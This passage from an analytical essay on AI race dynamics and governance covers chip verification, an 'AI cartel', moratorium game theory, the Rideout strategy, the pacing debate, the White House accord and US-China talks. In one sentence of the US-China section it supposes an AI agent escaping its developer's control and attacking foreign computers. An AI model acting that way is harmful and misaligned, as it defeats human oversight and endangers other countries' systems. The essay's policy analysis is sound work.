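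The fourth step raises the problem of secrets again, because checking what the chips are doing can reveal a great deal about algorithms, while counting them reveals little. No government is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its military data centers, but if the agreement exempted those sites, they would be the ones each side worried about most. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong for a limit on very large training runs, which governments could police fairly well for a few years with chip counts and satellites. They are probably right about limits on what people do with finished models.

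*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI advances until development can proceed safely, while letting people keep the AI applications they have now. The treaty would remove the reason to hurry only if every country able to build superintelligence joined it and believed the inspectors.

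### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognize without limiting AI itself. A cartel, a small group of leading states and companies, would set standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips, or come from development centers with no connection to civilian networks. They might also have to produce explanations of their decisions that people could audit. Members would check one another, and other countries would have to adopt the standards to get advanced military AI or security guarantees.

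AI companies might have commercial reasons to join an agreement that limits the race. When countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, the American chemical industry had reason to support a treaty that regulated its own plants, because it faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the United States did not join. Governments are large customers for AI, and could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the agreement's standards.

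The cartel would reduce the pressure to hurry without slowing AI research. It would make rivals' forces easier to see, so each side would have less reason to assume the worst. But a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners admit they are military. A state that wanted to cheat would leave it off, and its absence would seem to show that the system was civilian. The cartel would also conflict with the Pentagon's strategy, which calls for adopting commercial frontier models within 30 days of their release. Separate chips and special training would make that much harder.

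In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel assumes that the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. For it to work, cheating must also bring little lasting advantage, and the rules must not expose companies' important secrets. So the cartel suits a world in which AI leads are short and modest, and offers little to a government that believes the first mover will win everything.

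### Trading knowledge for restraint

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a similar trade could stop an AI race.

In one model, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it or repeating the leader's accidents. In return, the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

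Paying the laggard to stop racing wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid over time, it would pull further ahead until the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. If the leader instead made a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and resume racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

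When ordinary advances in AI are very valuable, whether rivals race depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more ahead, the leader no longer needs a deal. They call this the "Goldilocks" effect. When ordinary advances are worth less, a large gap also prevents a race, sometimes because the laggard gives up.

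The trade doesn't require perfect monitoring, which helps because AI is hard to inspect. But the laggard has to accept that its rival will reach the most powerful AI first. China might accept that if it expected to get the benefits later and its nuclear weapons to keep it safe in the meantime, but it would be foolish to accept if it expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Shared AI knowledge would also improve the laggard's armed forces. The American government currently restricts chip exports and complains about distillation, so it is far from offering to share what it knows.

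Gan finds a similar effect among companies. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Real open releases are delayed and incomplete, so they would slow companies much less.

### When a moratorium would suit both sides

Katzke and Futerman argue that two states might both prefer restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would be stable. Each of two states either pauses or races, and their model has four main variables:

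- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the states are equal.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence. A value of 2 means that the disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. A higher value makes it harder to predict who will win.

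A state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, so its safety level, s, is 0.85. A state that pauses is completely safe. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Neither state wants to break a joint pause as long as

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

This condition applies to the laggard, and the leader's is easier to meet because the leader is already likely to win. The table shows the paper's formulas applied to four cases.

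| Case | C needed for a stable joint pause | C needed for both to pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first, but Δ = 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds". In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption). If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both would rather pause, but each races if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. If C is above 8.9, both pause without needing any assurance (Safe Harmony).

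The last row can produce the fourth world, Subversion. Suppose C is 2. The leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, so it pauses to avoid a disaster. The laggard races because it sees this as its only chance to win. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and its rival less willing.

The model's "pause" is more attractive to states than a real moratorium would be, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the full benefit of perfectly safe superintelligence. Neither state would get that benefit during a real ban, which might last for decades, so some states that would accept the model's pause might reject a ban. The model also has only one round and assumes that both states know the values of all the variables.

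Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see the danger. They cite polls, open letters, and government actions in 2023 and 2024. There is good evidence of public concern. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The evidence about governments is weaker, since one of the main examples is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked.

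### Making second place less dangerous

A state has less reason to hurry if it can survive coming second. The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to ride out the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. The country would develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. The strategy doesn't try to win the race or slow it down.

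In the moratorium model, Rideout would lower W, and the table shows that even a modest reduction makes restraint easier. Rideout's biggest practical advantage is that it needs no treaty or inspectors. A country can back up its networks, spread out its data centers and protect its nuclear forces by itself, and most of these measures don't threaten anybody. But some countermeasures, such as a system for disabling an enemy's drones, might also help an invader, so rivals could misread preparation as a plan to attack.

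Rideout is a better answer to the fear of falling behind than to the danger that somebody loses control of superintelligence, because backup power stations won't help much against a system that can defeat every army. In the earlier RAND collection, Mueller also advised the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but noted that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate this to attract investors. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

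### Should the leader use its lead to slow down?

Aschenbrenner, although an advocate of racing, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a comfortable lead so that it could spend some months of it on safety at the critical moment. The argument has some merit, because a leader with a rival close behind has almost no time to fix a dangerous model.

The American lead in AI is small. If American models are seven months ahead of China's, a three-month pause by American companies would cut the lead to about four months at China's current pace, or less if China sped up. A second pause of the same length would use up most of the rest. The leading country can pause only once or twice, so it has to recognize the dangerous moment when it comes. Trying to build a bigger lead first makes rivals hurry, and a government that gains one may be reluctant to give any of it up.

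A single company has even less room to slow down. In Gan's model, if one of the three racing companies almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent. It would fall about four times as much if the same restraint bound all three. Because the companies that hold the national lead are also competing with one another, the country can use that lead to buy time only if a rule covers them all.

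### The pacing debate

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could agree on how fast that development should go.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require leading companies to assess their models' risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a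 general pause.

The waiting period targets the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that automated research cut the time between major models from four months to one. A 90-day wait would bring it back to about four. The faster AI research becomes, the more the rule slows it, so it would burden the companies relatively little until the danger that worries Amodei appeared.

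David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would benefit from rules they helped to write. The objection is fair for expensive tests, which large companies can afford more easily than new ones. It is less convincing for the wait, which would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

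Critics on the other side think Anthropic is asking for too little. In October, a bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked. It would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

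Both groups can point out that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so repeated delays would gradually use up the American lead. Amodei has long supported export controls, which could make the lead last longer. But controls also give Beijing a reason to distrust an American proposal to slow down together.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Gan, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, create an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

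The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, but it now has deadlines. On December 3 the White House said that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire their auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled what they should check.

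Better checks could catch dangerous models, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop new ones. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The companies use part of the improvement to race faster. Adding a common limit on speed lowers the chance to about 4 percent. The figures depend on a speculative scenario, and the model doesn't measure how well audits work. Gan's main point, that passing an audit doesn't reduce what a company gains by finishing first, is simpler and more convincing.

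### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States didn't immediately issue a similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By late September both governments had confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". The next exchange was due in November. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

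An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers. The developer's government could explain what had happened before the other side mistook the accident for a deliberate attack. The channel doesn't require either country to slow down or let anyone inspect its data centers.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent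 says* (2026). That is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's description does not specify what counts as being involved. It would cover a person who spends a few seconds approving a target from a flawed file, as well as a commander who approves a whole list of targets in the morning. The two countries are also still competing hard. The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts told CNA that such measures could test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

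### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of experts has met since 2017. Many members favor a ban on autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and limits on the rest. But the group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty that nearly everyone else wants.

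No country can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. In 2025, the United States also voted against a similar resolution. The expert group had until the end of 2026 to propose elements of an agreement, and there is still no binding treaty on these weapons.

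A treaty would also be hard to verify. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same. Even if an inspector took a drone apart and found that it needed a person's approval to fire, its owner could later remove that requirement with a software update.
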